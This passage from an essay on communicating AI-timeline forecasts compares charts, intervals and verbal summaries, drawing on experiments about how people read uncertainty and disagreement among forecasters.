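The second experiment also had people build the distribution of slides they expected for each boulder. When the difference between the boulders was small, people who had seen confidence intervals built distributions with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, compared with the true 15.3. People who had seen prediction intervals built distributions with a standard deviation of about 17.5 metres. The narrow confidence intervals had led people to underestimate how much single slides varied. Readers of the survey's band could likewise underestimate how much AI researchers' opinions vary, though the size of the error could be quite different, since the participants were comparing two boulders and the survey's readers are looking at one curve.

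### Drawing a distribution

Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, give some reason for optimism about how non-specialists read lopsided forecasts. They showed each of 619 people 100 numbers between 1 and 10, one at a time, in about a minute. The numbers came from one of six distributions, four of them lopsided. Some people then predicted another 100 draws by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Others answered direct questions about the new draws, such as which numbers would be 11th, 50th and 90th in order from smallest to largest.

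People were much more accurate when they placed balls than when they stated quantiles. Their average error over seven quantiles, including the smallest and largest balls, was 0.94 with balls and 2.09 with stated quantiles. Ranges that should have covered 80% of the draws covered 82% on average when the researchers calculated them from the balls, but only 48% when people stated the ends directly. About 60% of the people who stated quantiles gave some of them in an impossible order. So people had learned the shape of the distribution, whether or not it was lopsided, but many couldn't express it as quantiles.

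This also matters for how surveys collect forecasts. AI Impacts asks for three numbers, which is close to the method that did worse, while Metaculus has people shape a curve. If AI researchers are like Goldstein and Rothschild's participants, the ranges they state are narrower than their real uncertainty. That is far from certain, because researchers use probabilities more often and because the participants were recalling numbers they had just seen, which forecasters don't do. A survey that asked people to place balls in columns would have to assign dates to the columns, and that choice could influence the answers. One column for each year to 2040 and a single column for everything later might well produce earlier forecasts than one column per decade.

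### From minutes to decades

Of these displays, the bus forecasts are closest in shape to AI timelines, because both have longer tails on the late side. The curves in the seawater, boulder and sports experiments were symmetrical. Fygenson and Padilla avoided lopsided curves because earlier research had found them much harder to read, even for statistical experts. People are therefore likely to make larger errors reading a timeline's density curve than participants made in the seawater experiments.

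Fernandes and colleagues expect their findings to hold in other fields where people need to estimate probabilities and no single interval suits every decision. AI timelines fit that description, and counting six dots should be no harder when the dots stand for years instead of minutes. Fitting the dots on the page is harder. In the bus experiment, the most likely arrival times were between 5 and 25 minutes away. The last of the invented forecast's 20 dots falls in 2111, about 110 times as far away as the first. On an ordinary axis that included it, the six dots before 2031 would all fall in the first 5% of the width. A chart-maker could end the axis in 2060 and put the two remaining dots in a box marked "later", but none of these experiments tested a display like that.

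Bus riders also had practice. With the best displays, their scores rose by about 5 points over the 40 rounds as they saw the results of their choices. Someone reading an AGI forecast makes one decision and may wait decades to learn how it turned out. Riders who used dots or cumulative curves scored relatively well from the first rounds, so the advantage of these displays probably doesn't depend entirely on practice, but 97% is too high to expect from a reader who sees a chart once.

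Readers may also find it harder to think about a single event in terms of frequencies. A commuter can picture 20 mornings with the bus late on six of them, but the AI milestone will arrive once or not at all, so the 20 dots have to represent 20 possible futures.

Finally, the participants had little reason to doubt the distributions. The computer drew the bus's arrival from the same distribution it displayed, so a rider who read the chart correctly knew the true odds. An AI timeline is an opinion, so its readers must also decide how much to trust the forecaster. Neat rows of dots might make a guess look like a measurement, and people misled in this way could still score well in an experiment that tests only how accurately they read the dots.

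## How can a display show that forecasters disagree?

In two hypothetical panels of ten people, each person gives a probability that an AI milestone will arrive by the end of 2040. Everyone on the first panel says 50%, while on the second, five people say 5% and five say 95%. The mean, median and geometric mean of odds are all 50% for both panels, so switching between them wouldn't reveal the disagreement. An aggregate curve that passes through 50% at the end of 2040 therefore can't show whether the forecasters are all unsure or sharply divided.

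Knüppel and Krüger's formula for the variance of an aggregate separates the two cases. If arrival by 2040 counts as 1 and anything else as 0, a forecaster who gives it probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$:

| | Average uncertainty | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Five at 5%, five at 95% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |

Someone who trusts all ten people equally and has to act today could argue that the difference doesn't matter. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, describe this view and the objections to it. One objection is that the average depends on how many forecasts happen to be available. Another is that people may reasonably be warier of conflicting forecasts than of an agreed 50%. A rule that allows for this gives weight $\gamma$ to the best-case forecast and the rest to the worst case. If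 early arrival is the bad case, a person following the rule acts as though the chance were

$$\gamma\,p_{\text{low}} + (1-\gamma)\,p_{\text{high}}$$

Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost only if the chance of arrival by 2040 is above 60%. Nobody following this rule would pay for it with the first panel, but anyone whose $\gamma$ is below about 0.39 would pay for it with the second.

Disagreement also matters because a reader who found out which camp on the split panel was wrong could move from 50% to something near 5% or 95%, while the unanimous panel has no opposing camps to investigate.

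### The two panels in each display

| Display | Everyone at 50% | Five at 5%, five at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Average curve | Passes through 50% in 2040 | Passes through 50% in 2040 |
| A thin cumulative line per person | Ten lines meet at 50% | Two bundles, at 5% and 95% |
| Band covering the middle half of people | No width in 2040 | Runs from 5% to 95% |
| One row per named person | Ten rows reading 50% | Five rows of each, with names |
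| Overlaid density curves | Every curve has half its area before 2041 | Five curves lie almost wholly before 2041, five almost wholly after |
| Histogram of probabilities for 2040 | One bar of ten people | Two bars of five |

All of these except the average curve distinguish the two panels, but the band can hide disagreement in a slightly different panel. If six people say 50%, two say 5% and two say 95%, the band for the middle half has no width, even though four in ten people hold extreme views. Adamczewski's band for AI researchers is wide enough not to suggest agreement, but a similar band could wrongly suggest it for another group.

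Histograms are the easiest display to read, because each person adds one unit of height. They also show some of each person's own uncertainty, since an answer near 50% is less certain than one near 0% or 100%. But each histogram covers only one year. Ten people who agree on 50% by 2040 might give anything from 2% to 45% by 2030, and a histogram for 2040 wouldn't show that disagreement. Using two or three histograms, for an early, a middle and a late year, would fix most of this problem.

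For a small group, it works best to give each forecaster a named row, because readers can look up what that person has written and find out why she differs from the others. A range such as the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% for November 2026 gives only the ends, so readers can't tell whether the authors are in two camps or evenly spread. Names don't help in a survey of thousands, so AI Impacts drew thin lines for a random sample of respondents instead.

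### Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil on one chart

The 2023 discussion *AI Timelines* overlays Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's density curves for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. A second chart shows their curves for the year when humanity's energy use reaches 1,000 times its current level. Keeping the forecasters the same while changing the event helps readers see which differences come from the people and which from the milestone.

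Toby Ord, who reprinted the remote-work chart in his essay for Forethought, pointed out that the three curves have the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts, and that they overlap a lot. Medians alone would hide the overlap. But density curves make some of the disagreement hard to judge. Suppose that all three waits were lognormal around the forecasters' real medians, with the invented forecast's sigma of 1.2. The real curves will differ, but the pattern should be similar:

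| | Median wait | Height of the peak | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 17% per year | 78% |
| Cotra | 13 years | 5% per year | 41% |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2% per year | 12% |

In a density plot, Kokotajlo's peak would be ten times as high as Erdil's, and Fygenson and Padilla's experiments suggest that some readers would think the taller curve was more likely to be right. Cumulative curves of the same forecasts would all run between 0% and 100%. A reader could see the three probabilities at ten years, which are 78%, 41% and 12%, and find each median where the curve crosses 50%.

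The discussion includes a warning that its graphs are "very rough" and not very robust in the tails, so they are seriously limited as a guide to the chance of arrival within two years or after 2100.

The text gives reasons for the disagreement that overlaid curves can't show. Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's captured most of what mattered. He said that if he had been sure of it, he would have agreed with Cotra about remote jobs. His curve is so much later because he saw no other clear path to AGI if that kind of model was wrong. Kokotajlo accepted the model as a starting point, but his estimate of the computation needed for training was a few powers of ten lower than Cotra's. So Erdil and Cotra mainly disagreed about whether to trust the model, and Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed about its inputs. A one-line note beside each curve could have explained this.

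### A chart of 1,128 people

Our World in Data, a website that charts global trends for general readers, published a comparison of expert timelines in February 2023. Aldred (2023), who shared it in *[Our World in Data] AI timelines*, breaks down its 1,128 people into 812 individual AI experts, 315 Metaculus forecasters, and Cotra. The comparison shows the experts' forecasts individually, so readers can see how widely they vary. It shows only an aggregate of the Metaculus forecasts, which hides any disagreement among those forecasters. A reader who compares that single estimate with the experts' scattered forecasts could easily conclude that Metaculus users agree with each other.

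The chart's main message, that there is no consensus, is clear and correct. It is less clear in a version for readers of the World Economic Forum's website, Roser (2023), *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*. The summary mentions "significant disagreement" and then reports that 90% believe it's plausible that the AI transformation could happen within the next 100 years. The 90% is a share of people, and the summary gives no probability for "plausible". On the split panel, everyone thinks arrival by 2040 is plausible if a 5% chance is enough, but only half do if the chance must be at least 50%.

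80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* instead sorts forecasts into five groups by type of forecaster. It discusses each group's weaknesses, which gives readers a possible reason for the disagreement, and concludes that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. However, showing a single figure for each group can make its members seem to agree more than they do.

### A dashboard of medians

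Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timelines Dashboard* preserves a February 2026 copy of a website that displays "median year predictions" from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Under the heading "When Will We Get AGI?", it combines these forecasts:

| Site | Event | Form of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | Date |
| Metaculus | General AI | Date |
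| Metaculus | AI passes a long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Date |
| Manifold | AI passes a "high quality" Turing test | Distribution over years |
| Kalshi | AI passes the Turing test before 2030 | One probability |

These forecasts could differ even without disagreement, because one person could give different dates for the five questions. She might expect AI to pass a Turing test in 2028 but not to meet all the conditions for general AI, including building the model car, until 2033. Likewise, the Metaculus medians for weakly general and general AI could be years apart even if all the site's users agreed on both dates.

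Differences between milestones can also hide disagreement. If Manifold's users expect faster progress than Metaculus's but are forecasting a harder test, the two medians could match. The fairest comparison on the dashboard is between the Turing tests on Metaculus and Manifold, but even those tests have different rules.

Kalshi's forecast gives the probability of an event before a set date, without a median date. Suppose that at the start of 2027 its users gave a 20% chance that the event would happen before 2030. If the waiting time is lognormal, the median would be mid-2031 with a sigma of 0.5, or early 2035 with a sigma of 1.2. A dashboard therefore needs separate charts for probabilities and dates, or at least a visible note explaining how its makers converted one into the other.

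Most of the dashboard's spread probably comes from differences between its milestones. The dashboard would be more useful if it had one panel per milestone and showed each crowd's 25% and 75% dates alongside the median. The website gives every question's full title and lets visitors download the data, so a careful reader can make these changes herself.

### Ten pandemic forecasts, or one summary

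None of the experiments on showing several forecasts at once used AI timelines. Many used COVID-19 forecasts, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received them from more than 20 teams every week. The CDC published these forecasts separately and as an "ensemble", a single forecast made from their medians.

Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff (2025), in *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, tested both displays on 309 Americans. Participants had to advise imaginary friends on whether to send an unvaccinated child back to school, given that the friends would accept up to 300 new cases per 100,000 people. One group saw ten real forecasts side by side, each with its own intervals. Another saw the ensemble, and a third saw both. The first two groups then saw the display they had missed. Participants also gave a 95% range for next week's cases:

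| First display | Average width of range | Advised sending the child | Width after seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten forecasts | 414 cases | 37.5% | 296 cases |
| Ensemble | 256 cases | 49% | 403 cases |
| Both together | 305 cases | 55% | |

People who saw only the ten forecasts were the least sure and the most cautious. Two teams had predicted much higher numbers than the rest, and these outliers seem to have caused most of the difference. The evidence on how sure people were is not very strong, since a comparison of averages found a significant difference but a test based on ranks did not. That would happen if a few people reacted strongly to the outliers and most did not.

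When people saw the other display, they changed their ranges but hardly changed their advice. Of those who began with the ten forecasts, 36.5% still advised sending the child, so the first display may have had a lasting effect. The group that saw everything at once was the most willing to send the child, which suggests that showing disagreement alongside a summary doesn't have to make people more cautious. That group also rated its charts about as helpful as the other groups rated theirs.

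In a second study, 316 people saw the ten forecasts in random order, sorted by best guess, or sorted by interval width. Sorting by width drew attention to the outliers and produced the widest ranges, 839 compared with 657 for random order. Adding the ensemble removed the difference. Yang and colleagues recommend showing both displays by default instead of putting one behind a click. Row order may also matter in a table of named AI forecasters, since a table that ends with the person whose 90% date is 2070 may look more uncertain than an alphabetical one.

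### Trust and the number of lines

People tend to trust the displays that hide disagreement. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) showed 200 people charts of expected COVID-19 deaths with either 1 to 15 forecast lines or a 95% interval, and asked them to rate each chart's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. Participants trusted the interval most, followed by a single median line. A chart with two lines scored 36 points below the interval. Trust then rose with the number of lines but levelled off at nine, still about 20 points below the interval.

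Deaths fell by 32% over those two weeks. People trusted the interval and the single line most, but these displays were among the worst at leading them to expect the drop. The same trade-off appeared in a second experiment with 299 people, in which charts with five or more lines led to much better predictions. But this is only one outcome, and those charts might have scored worst if deaths had risen.

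Two lines also left more people unsure what would happen. In the second experiment's basic version, 49 of the 99 people who saw two forecasts gave that answer, compared with 5 who saw the interval. The experiment left these answers out of its accuracy scores. But "unsure" may be the best answer available when two forecasters contradict each other, and readers who reach it from a chart have learned something true.

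In a third experiment, 800 people saw one interval chart, labeled as a 25%, 50%, 95% or 99% interval. Average trust was 51, 53, 70 and 67, respectively. So people noticed the label but barely distinguished 25% from 50%, or 95% from 99%. Readers of Adamczewski's band for the middle half of AI researchers may likewise have little sense of how many researchers it leaves out.

A chart of conflicting AI forecasts arguably deserves less trust than a chart of forecasts that agree, so more trust isn't always better. Still, a government office that wants people to act on a chart has a reason to prefer the single band. There is some evidence against that preference. In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) found that charts of all 35 available forecasts, or of six chosen by an expert, consistently changed what people believed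 about their own risk.

### Which lines to draw

If nine lines are enough, someone has to choose which forecasts to show. *Striking a Balance* (2024) tests a simple method on sets of 24 to 44 COVID-19 forecasts. A computer sorts the forecasts into eight clusters by where they end up, then draws one line from each cluster. An outlier can form its own cluster, which keeps it on the chart.

In an experiment with 695 people, those who saw the eight lines predicted deaths more accurately than those who saw every line. Their average error was about 15 pixels smaller than the other group's 93, and they were 9 points less surprised by the outcome on a 100-point scale. Because the eight-line group had joined seven weeks after the others and was younger, the researchers repeated the comparison with 389 new people. The difference in accuracy fell to 10 pixels and was barely statistically significant,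 but the difference in surprise hardly changed. Trust differed little between most designs, so the trade-off that Padilla and colleagues found looks weaker here.

For a survey of AI researchers, this method would have one advantage over a random sample of lines, which can miss a minority view if the sample is small. But it gives every cluster one line, whatever its size, so a panel with nine people at 5% and one at 95% would become two lines, just as the split panel would. Printing the number of people beside each line would solve this. Making the lines darker for larger clusters would be riskier. In a related design that did this, some participants based their predictions on the darkest lines, and people who saw the design were more surprised by the outcome than those who saw every forecast.

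### What readers do with a dissenter

Sarma and colleagues tested cumulative curves, the form that most AI surveys use. Participants decided whether to buy blankets for alpacas before a night that might be freezing. Blankets cost $1,000, and a freezing night without them cost $5,000, so buying was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was at least 20%. In one experiment, 156 people saw either seven evenly spaced curves or a band showing only the outermost two. Both groups leaned towards the worst-case forecast.

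In another experiment, 142 people saw 19 curves close together and one far away, and they relied mainly on the cluster. This makes sense if the 19 forecasters worked independently, but many AI forecasters extrapolate the same few measurements, in which case 19 curves contain much less evidence than they seem to. A band spanning the outermost curves keeps readers from counting forecasters, but it looks the same whether a panel of ten splits five to five or nine to one.

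People also differ in how they interpret multiple forecasts. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, ran two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye. Others picked one forecast and ignored the rest, and some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two curves cross. On an overlay like the one from 2023, a crossing means only that two forecasters give that year the same probability density, but readers might mistake it for a date the forecasters agree on.

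### Lines that mean different things

In *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions*, Toet and colleagues (2019) showed non-experts the early growth of a three-month-old child and asked them to judge how long the child would be at age two relative to other children. The researchers compared a plot of 20 separate lines, each the growth record of a similar child, with six summaries showing an average and a standard deviation. The summaries led people to overestimate probabilities substantially, and the separate lines gave the smallest overall bias. People who were less comfortable with numbers made larger errors.

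This is good evidence for drawing lines, but each line showed something that had happened to a real child, so the evidence is about uncertainty rather than disagreement. AI timeline charts use lines for both. Each line in METR's chart of 40 model runs is a possible future under one model, while each line in AI Impacts' chart is one researcher's whole forecast. A reader who confused the two might think that METR had asked 40 people, or that a researcher's line showed how AI will develop.

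In the first two experiments on the number of lines in COVID-19 forecast charts, 35 people mistakenly thought the forecasts differed because each one used data from a different state. The chart was labeled to show that every forecast was for the whole United States.

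## What should a short summary for the public say?

Most people who hear about an AI forecast never see its chart. They get a sentence in a news story or speech, with room for two or three numbers at most. Newspapers wrote that sentence badly when they compared the old modes of *AI 2027* with new medians, so forecasters have good reason to write it themselves. Several people have proposed ways to write it.

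### An interval in place of a date

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues against giving any single year. He thinks most people treat a named year as a deadline, after which they can complain that the forecast was wrong, though academics may hope people will read it as a median. If the year passes without the predicted event, the public may stop listening to the forecaster and everyone associated with her, even if she never gave more than even odds. Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027.

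He would give an 80% interval instead. His main example is Kokotajlo's forecast of January 2026 for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which could reach the public in any of these forms:

| Summary | Kokotajlo, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2028 (27% chance of arrival by then) |
| Median | 2030 |
| 80% interval | 2027 to some time after 2050 |
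| Split by US presidential term | 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, 24% later |

Ord imagines Kokotajlo explaining his distribution to a policymaker, who concludes that he has no idea when AI of this kind will arrive. In her summary, it could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside even that range. Ord thinks the same summary would fit his own distribution. He admits that "no idea" understates how much the forecast tells people, but he still prefers it to a single number of years.

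The interval gives a fair impression of the range but doesn't show which dates are most likely. The probabilities for the first two presidential terms add up to 63%, so Kokotajlo thought AI of this kind would probably arrive before January 2033. Someone who heard only "2027 to after 2050" might well guess a date around 2040. The split by term is more informative than the interval, though Ord doesn't propose it as public wording.

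His own planning also relies on a probability by date. A book takes about five years to have much impact, and he gives roughly a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world within that time, so he estimates that a new book would keep about 80% of its value. He couldn't have worked out that one-in-five chance from his 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

Kokotajlo now expects AI sooner than the table suggests. He moved his dates earlier in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, and the team shortened its timelines slightly again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

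### Two dates, each with a probability

Adamczewski had to summarize thousands of forecasts by AI researchers instead of one. He urges people not to reduce his merged curve to the year with a 50% chance, and offers three wordings for different amounts of space:

- The longest gives the median expert's 20% date (2048) and 80% date (2103), and then adds the range of probabilities that the middle half of experts gave for each of those years.
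- A shorter one says that surveyed experts think automating all tasks or occupations is "unlikely (20%)" to be feasible by 2048, but "probably will (80%)" be by 2103.
- The shortest says that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103".

Only the longest of the public wordings proposed here shows how much experts disagree. Adamczewski points out that it simplifies, because no expert answered a question about 2048 or 2103. He adds that writers can round the years to 2050 and 2100 without losing anything valuable.

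The shortest wording is much worse than the other two. It drops both percentages, so readers can't tell that 40% of the probability lies outside the range. A minister could easily take the sentence to mean that nothing will happen before 2048, even though the median expert gives a one in five chance of an earlier date. Adamczewski recommends this version only when space is very tight, and even then mainly because a lone median year would be worse.

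### Three quantiles, as with test scores

One reader of Ord's essay suggested publishing the 25% date, the median and the 75% date. American universities report admitted students' test scores this way, and teenagers and their parents seem to understand them. With more space, a forecaster could add the 5% and 95% dates.

For Kokotajlo's forecast, the three dates would be roughly the end of 2028, 2030 and the end of 2036. They show that the forecast is lopsided, which the 80% interval alone does not. But they leave out the long tail, so readers couldn't tell that he gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050.

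Another reader objected that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people, and added that few of his friends were American. His figure is a guess about people he knows, but a little evidence supports his concern. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups about breast cancer screening in which women looked at a graph with a confidence interval. The interval confused the less-educated groups and reduced their trust in the information, while the more-educated groups generally wanted patients to see it.

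The comparison with test scores could also mislead people who understand it. A university's range shows how scores differ between students, but a forecaster's quantiles describe her uncertainty about one date. Someone used to score ranges might take "2028, 2030, 2036" to mean that a quarter of experts expect AI by 2028. The format would work better for showing disagreement among experts, with each expert's median in place of a student's score.

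### Does a range cost the forecaster trust?

A forecast of "between 3 and 100 years" sounds like a refusal to answer, and even much narrower ranges can have this effect. The reader who worried about three numbers had been telling people that AI "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and most of them seemed to find this vague and unhelpful.

Experiments on trust are more encouraging. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the four experiments, the two ways of expressing uncertainty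 had quite different effects:

| Added to the estimate | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 standard deviations | −0.03 (not significant) |
| A statement that the number is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range made people trust the number slightly less, which is reasonable if they hadn't realised it was uncertain. It didn't noticeably affect their trust in the people who produced the number. The researchers then added a range to a live BBC News article about unemployment. Among 1,531 readers who answered questions, the range affected neither kind of trust.

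In the third online experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000" trusted the figure less than people who saw only the central estimate of 116,000. Trust didn't fall significantly when the range appeared in brackets after the central estimate. If the same is true of AI forecasts, Ord's interval should accompany the median date rather than replace it.

People might react differently to uncertainty about the future than to uncertainty about a present fact such as unemployment. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this with 2,309 people in the UK in May 2020. Some read a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day for the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or in the forecasters. However,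 they cite an earlier experiment in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists.

People can also react in opposite ways even when the average effect is small. In the older studies covered by the 2019 review on communicating uncertainty, 25% to 49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

People also seem willing to act on forecasts with ranges. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 people, mostly about sports results. Participants made their own predictions, saw an adviser's, and earned money for accuracy. Some saw only the adviser's best guess, such as 45 points in an American football game. Others were also told there was a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. When the adviser's prediction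 came with an interval, people chose it over their own about 3 percentage points more often. The effect was small, but it was in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies and didn't depend on whether the interval covered 75% or 95%.

All of these ranges were far narrower than those for AI. The upper end of the COVID-19 forecast was about three times the lower end. In the invented forecast, the 80% interval runs from a wait of 1.7 years to one of 37 years, more than 20 times as long. Gaertig and Simmons recommend "reasonably-sized" intervals, and it's unclear whether people would consider this one reasonable.

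A very wide range may be a problem mainly when a rival offers a narrower one. In Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues' *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, people compared forecasts by two teams of scientists, such as warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and warming of 2.2 to 5.4°C. The first range contains the second, so it is more likely to include the true value. Yet when asked which forecast was more certain to be correct, only about 40% of people chose the wider one. In one experiment, people also thought the team with the narrower range had more expertise.

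Wide forecasts such as Ord's 3 to 100 years compete for attention with narrow ones such as Amodei's "2026 or 2027", and many people will probably think that Amodei knows more because his range is narrower. Stating the probability should help. Løhre and colleagues cite a study in which most people considered a wide interval with a 90% probability more certain than a narrow one with 50%. So "an 80% chance of arrival between 2028 and 2064" is better than "between 2028 and 2064".

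Løhre and colleagues also suggest giving a narrow interval and a wide one together. For the invented forecast, that would mean a 50% chance of arrival between mid-2030 and the end of 2044, and an 80% chance between September 2028 and early 2064. They concede that this further complicates an already complicated subject. Four dates and two percentages are probably too much for one sentence.

According to *The boundary effect*, a paper on how people judge prediction intervals after the event, wide ranges may look better in retrospect because they cover more outcomes. This supports Ord's argument about deadlines. If AI hasn't arrived by 2036, a forecaster who said "2035" will look wrong, but one who said "2028 to 2064" won't. But the paper also suggests that people treat an outcome just outside a range as a different kind of error from one just inside it. They may not excuse a forecaster whose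 80% interval misses, even though such intervals should miss one time in five.

### "Likely", "probably" and "we don't know"

Words avoid the problem of too many numbers, but Van der Bles and colleagues note that earlier research found considerable variation in how people interpret "likely" and "unlikely". Suppose two writers summarize the invented forecast. One uses "likely" for any chance above 55%, and the other only for chances above 85%. The first can write that AI is likely to arrive by spring 2036, while the second can only write that it is likely to arrive by late 2054. Readers would think the two writers had different forecasts.

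Words like "likely" can also mislead the public when several groups make forecasts. In Mislavsky and Gaertig's *Combining probability forecasts* (2019), people who heard two forecasts of 60% tended to average them and stay at 60%, but people who heard "likely" twice tended to conclude "very likely". That would be sensible if the second forecaster had independent evidence, but AI forecasters often rely on the same few measurements. Three groups that each say "likely by 2040" could therefore leave the public much surer than any of the groups are. This would probably not happen if each group said 68%.

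The choice of word can also change which outcome people think about. Løhre and colleagues explain that "likely" draws attention to the chance that something will happen, and "uncertain" to the chance that it won't. A forecaster who gives AI a 20% chance of arriving by a given date could call that "unlikely" or say she "can't rule it out". Both are accurate, but the first sounds reassuring and the second sounds like a warning. Putting the percentage in brackets after the word, as Adamczewski does, largely solves this.

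When the reader with the baffled friends asked what to say to non-specialists, Ord said he didn't yet know the best way to do it, but that admitting uncertainty is honest and many audiences appreciate it. He suggested saying, without percentages, that leading AI forecasters "can't rule out" AI arriving before 2030 and think it "will probably happen before 2040". The reader replied that this might work for policymakers but less well for his friends.

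The invented forecaster could use the same sentence, since she gives a 21% chance before 2030 and a 66% chance before 2040. Someone who gives 2% and 95% could use it too. The sentence is easy to remember and much better than a single year, but a listener can't tell from it whether early arrival is a remote possibility or a serious one.

In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded in July, Ord went further and said that the best single summary is "We don't know". This is risky on its own, because vague statements of uncertainty damaged trust more than ranges did in the trust experiments. In earlier experiments by Gaertig and Simmons, people rated confident advisers above those who said they were "not sure", but didn't rate advisers lower for giving ranges or probabilities. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*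 reports one exception: people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". Ord's fuller version is better because it adds that AI could come next year or four presidential terms from now.

Vague wording also makes forecasts impossible to score. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Sherman Kent's complaint that US intelligence analysts were reluctant to state their confidence explicitly. Climate scientists have had similar arguments, even after people read more confidence into their imprecise forecasts than the scientists had intended. If AI arrives in 2045, nobody will be able to say how wrong "probably before 2040" was. A forecaster who had said 66% could at least check whether about two thirds of her forecasts near 66% came true.

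### Officials who pick a convenient date

A broad range could also give governments an excuse not to spend money. If experts say AI could arrive at any time from next year to after 2050, a reluctant minister can choose 2045 and claim that experts consider it credible. Ord expects many ministers to do this.

He replies that uncertainty obliges them to prepare for every credible date. In the interview he compares AI to a volcano near a town, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town can't build barriers against the lava within a year, so it needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the barriers, because otherwise it would waste the extra time if the eruption came late. In the essay he adds that waiting for the experts to agree isn't a solution either, because they may not agree until it is too late for anything but a hasty and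 clumsy response.

This is good advice, but it works only if the minister accepts it. Every year in the range "2027 to after 2050" looks equally respectable, so he can choose the convenient one. A sentence such as "a 28% chance by January 2029" could make that choice harder to defend, because he would have to explain why he is ignoring a risk of more than one in four. Even that may not be enough. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, said that some people in government already have short or broad timelines and that this has almost no effect on what their governments do.

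### One forecast in five sentences

Here is how the invented forecast would look in each form, set against the four things that a display should let readers recover:

| Sentence | Early arrival | Late arrival or never | Spread of opinion | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It will arrive around 2035." | No | No | No | Only if the writer replaces "it" |
| "There is an 80% chance that it will arrive between late 2028 and 2064." | Partly: suggests 10% before late 2028 | Partly: suggests 10% after 2064 | No | Same |
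| "There is a 28% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2030 and a 68% chance by the end of 2040." | Yes | Partly: 32% after 2040 | No | Same |
| "The chance is 28% by the end of 2030, 40% in the 2030s, 14% in the 2040s and 18% later or never." | Yes | Yes | No | Same |
| "We can't rule it out before 2030, and it will probably arrive before 2040." | Only vaguely | No | No | Same |

(In the fourth sentence, "the 2030s" means 2031 to 2040 and "the 2040s" means 2041 to 2050.)

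The 80% interval is a worse summary than it first seems. A listener can work out the 10% chance beyond each end only if she knows that forecasters usually split the remaining 20% equally. She also can't calculate from it the chance by 2030, which is nearly three times the chance by late 2028.

The split by period gives the most information and shows "never" most clearly. If the forecaster gives "never" a 10% chance, her 80% interval has no upper end, but the split becomes 25%, 36%, 13%, 16% later and 10% never. Five percentages are hard to take in by ear, though, so the two probabilities by year may be better for radio or a headline.

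The table's sentences all describe one person's forecast, so they cannot show disagreement. To show how much a group's members differ, the single date would need one extra range, the two probabilities would need two, as in Adamczewski's longest wording, and the split by period would need at least four. A writer with little space therefore has to choose between more detail about the typical forecast and some indication of how many experts reject it.

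Naming the event takes less space, and leaving it out can do more harm than choosing a poor format. Ord writes that leading forecasters expect "it" before 2040, while Adamczewski writes that experts think full automation is unlikely by 2048. Someone who heard both would conclude that one of them must be wrong. But Adamczewski was describing AI researchers surveyed in 2023 about machines that could do every task or occupation. Ord was describing a smaller group of forecasters in 2026, and he meant AI powerful enough to take over the world. Adding the five words "AI researchers surveyed in 2023" would have removed much of the confusion.
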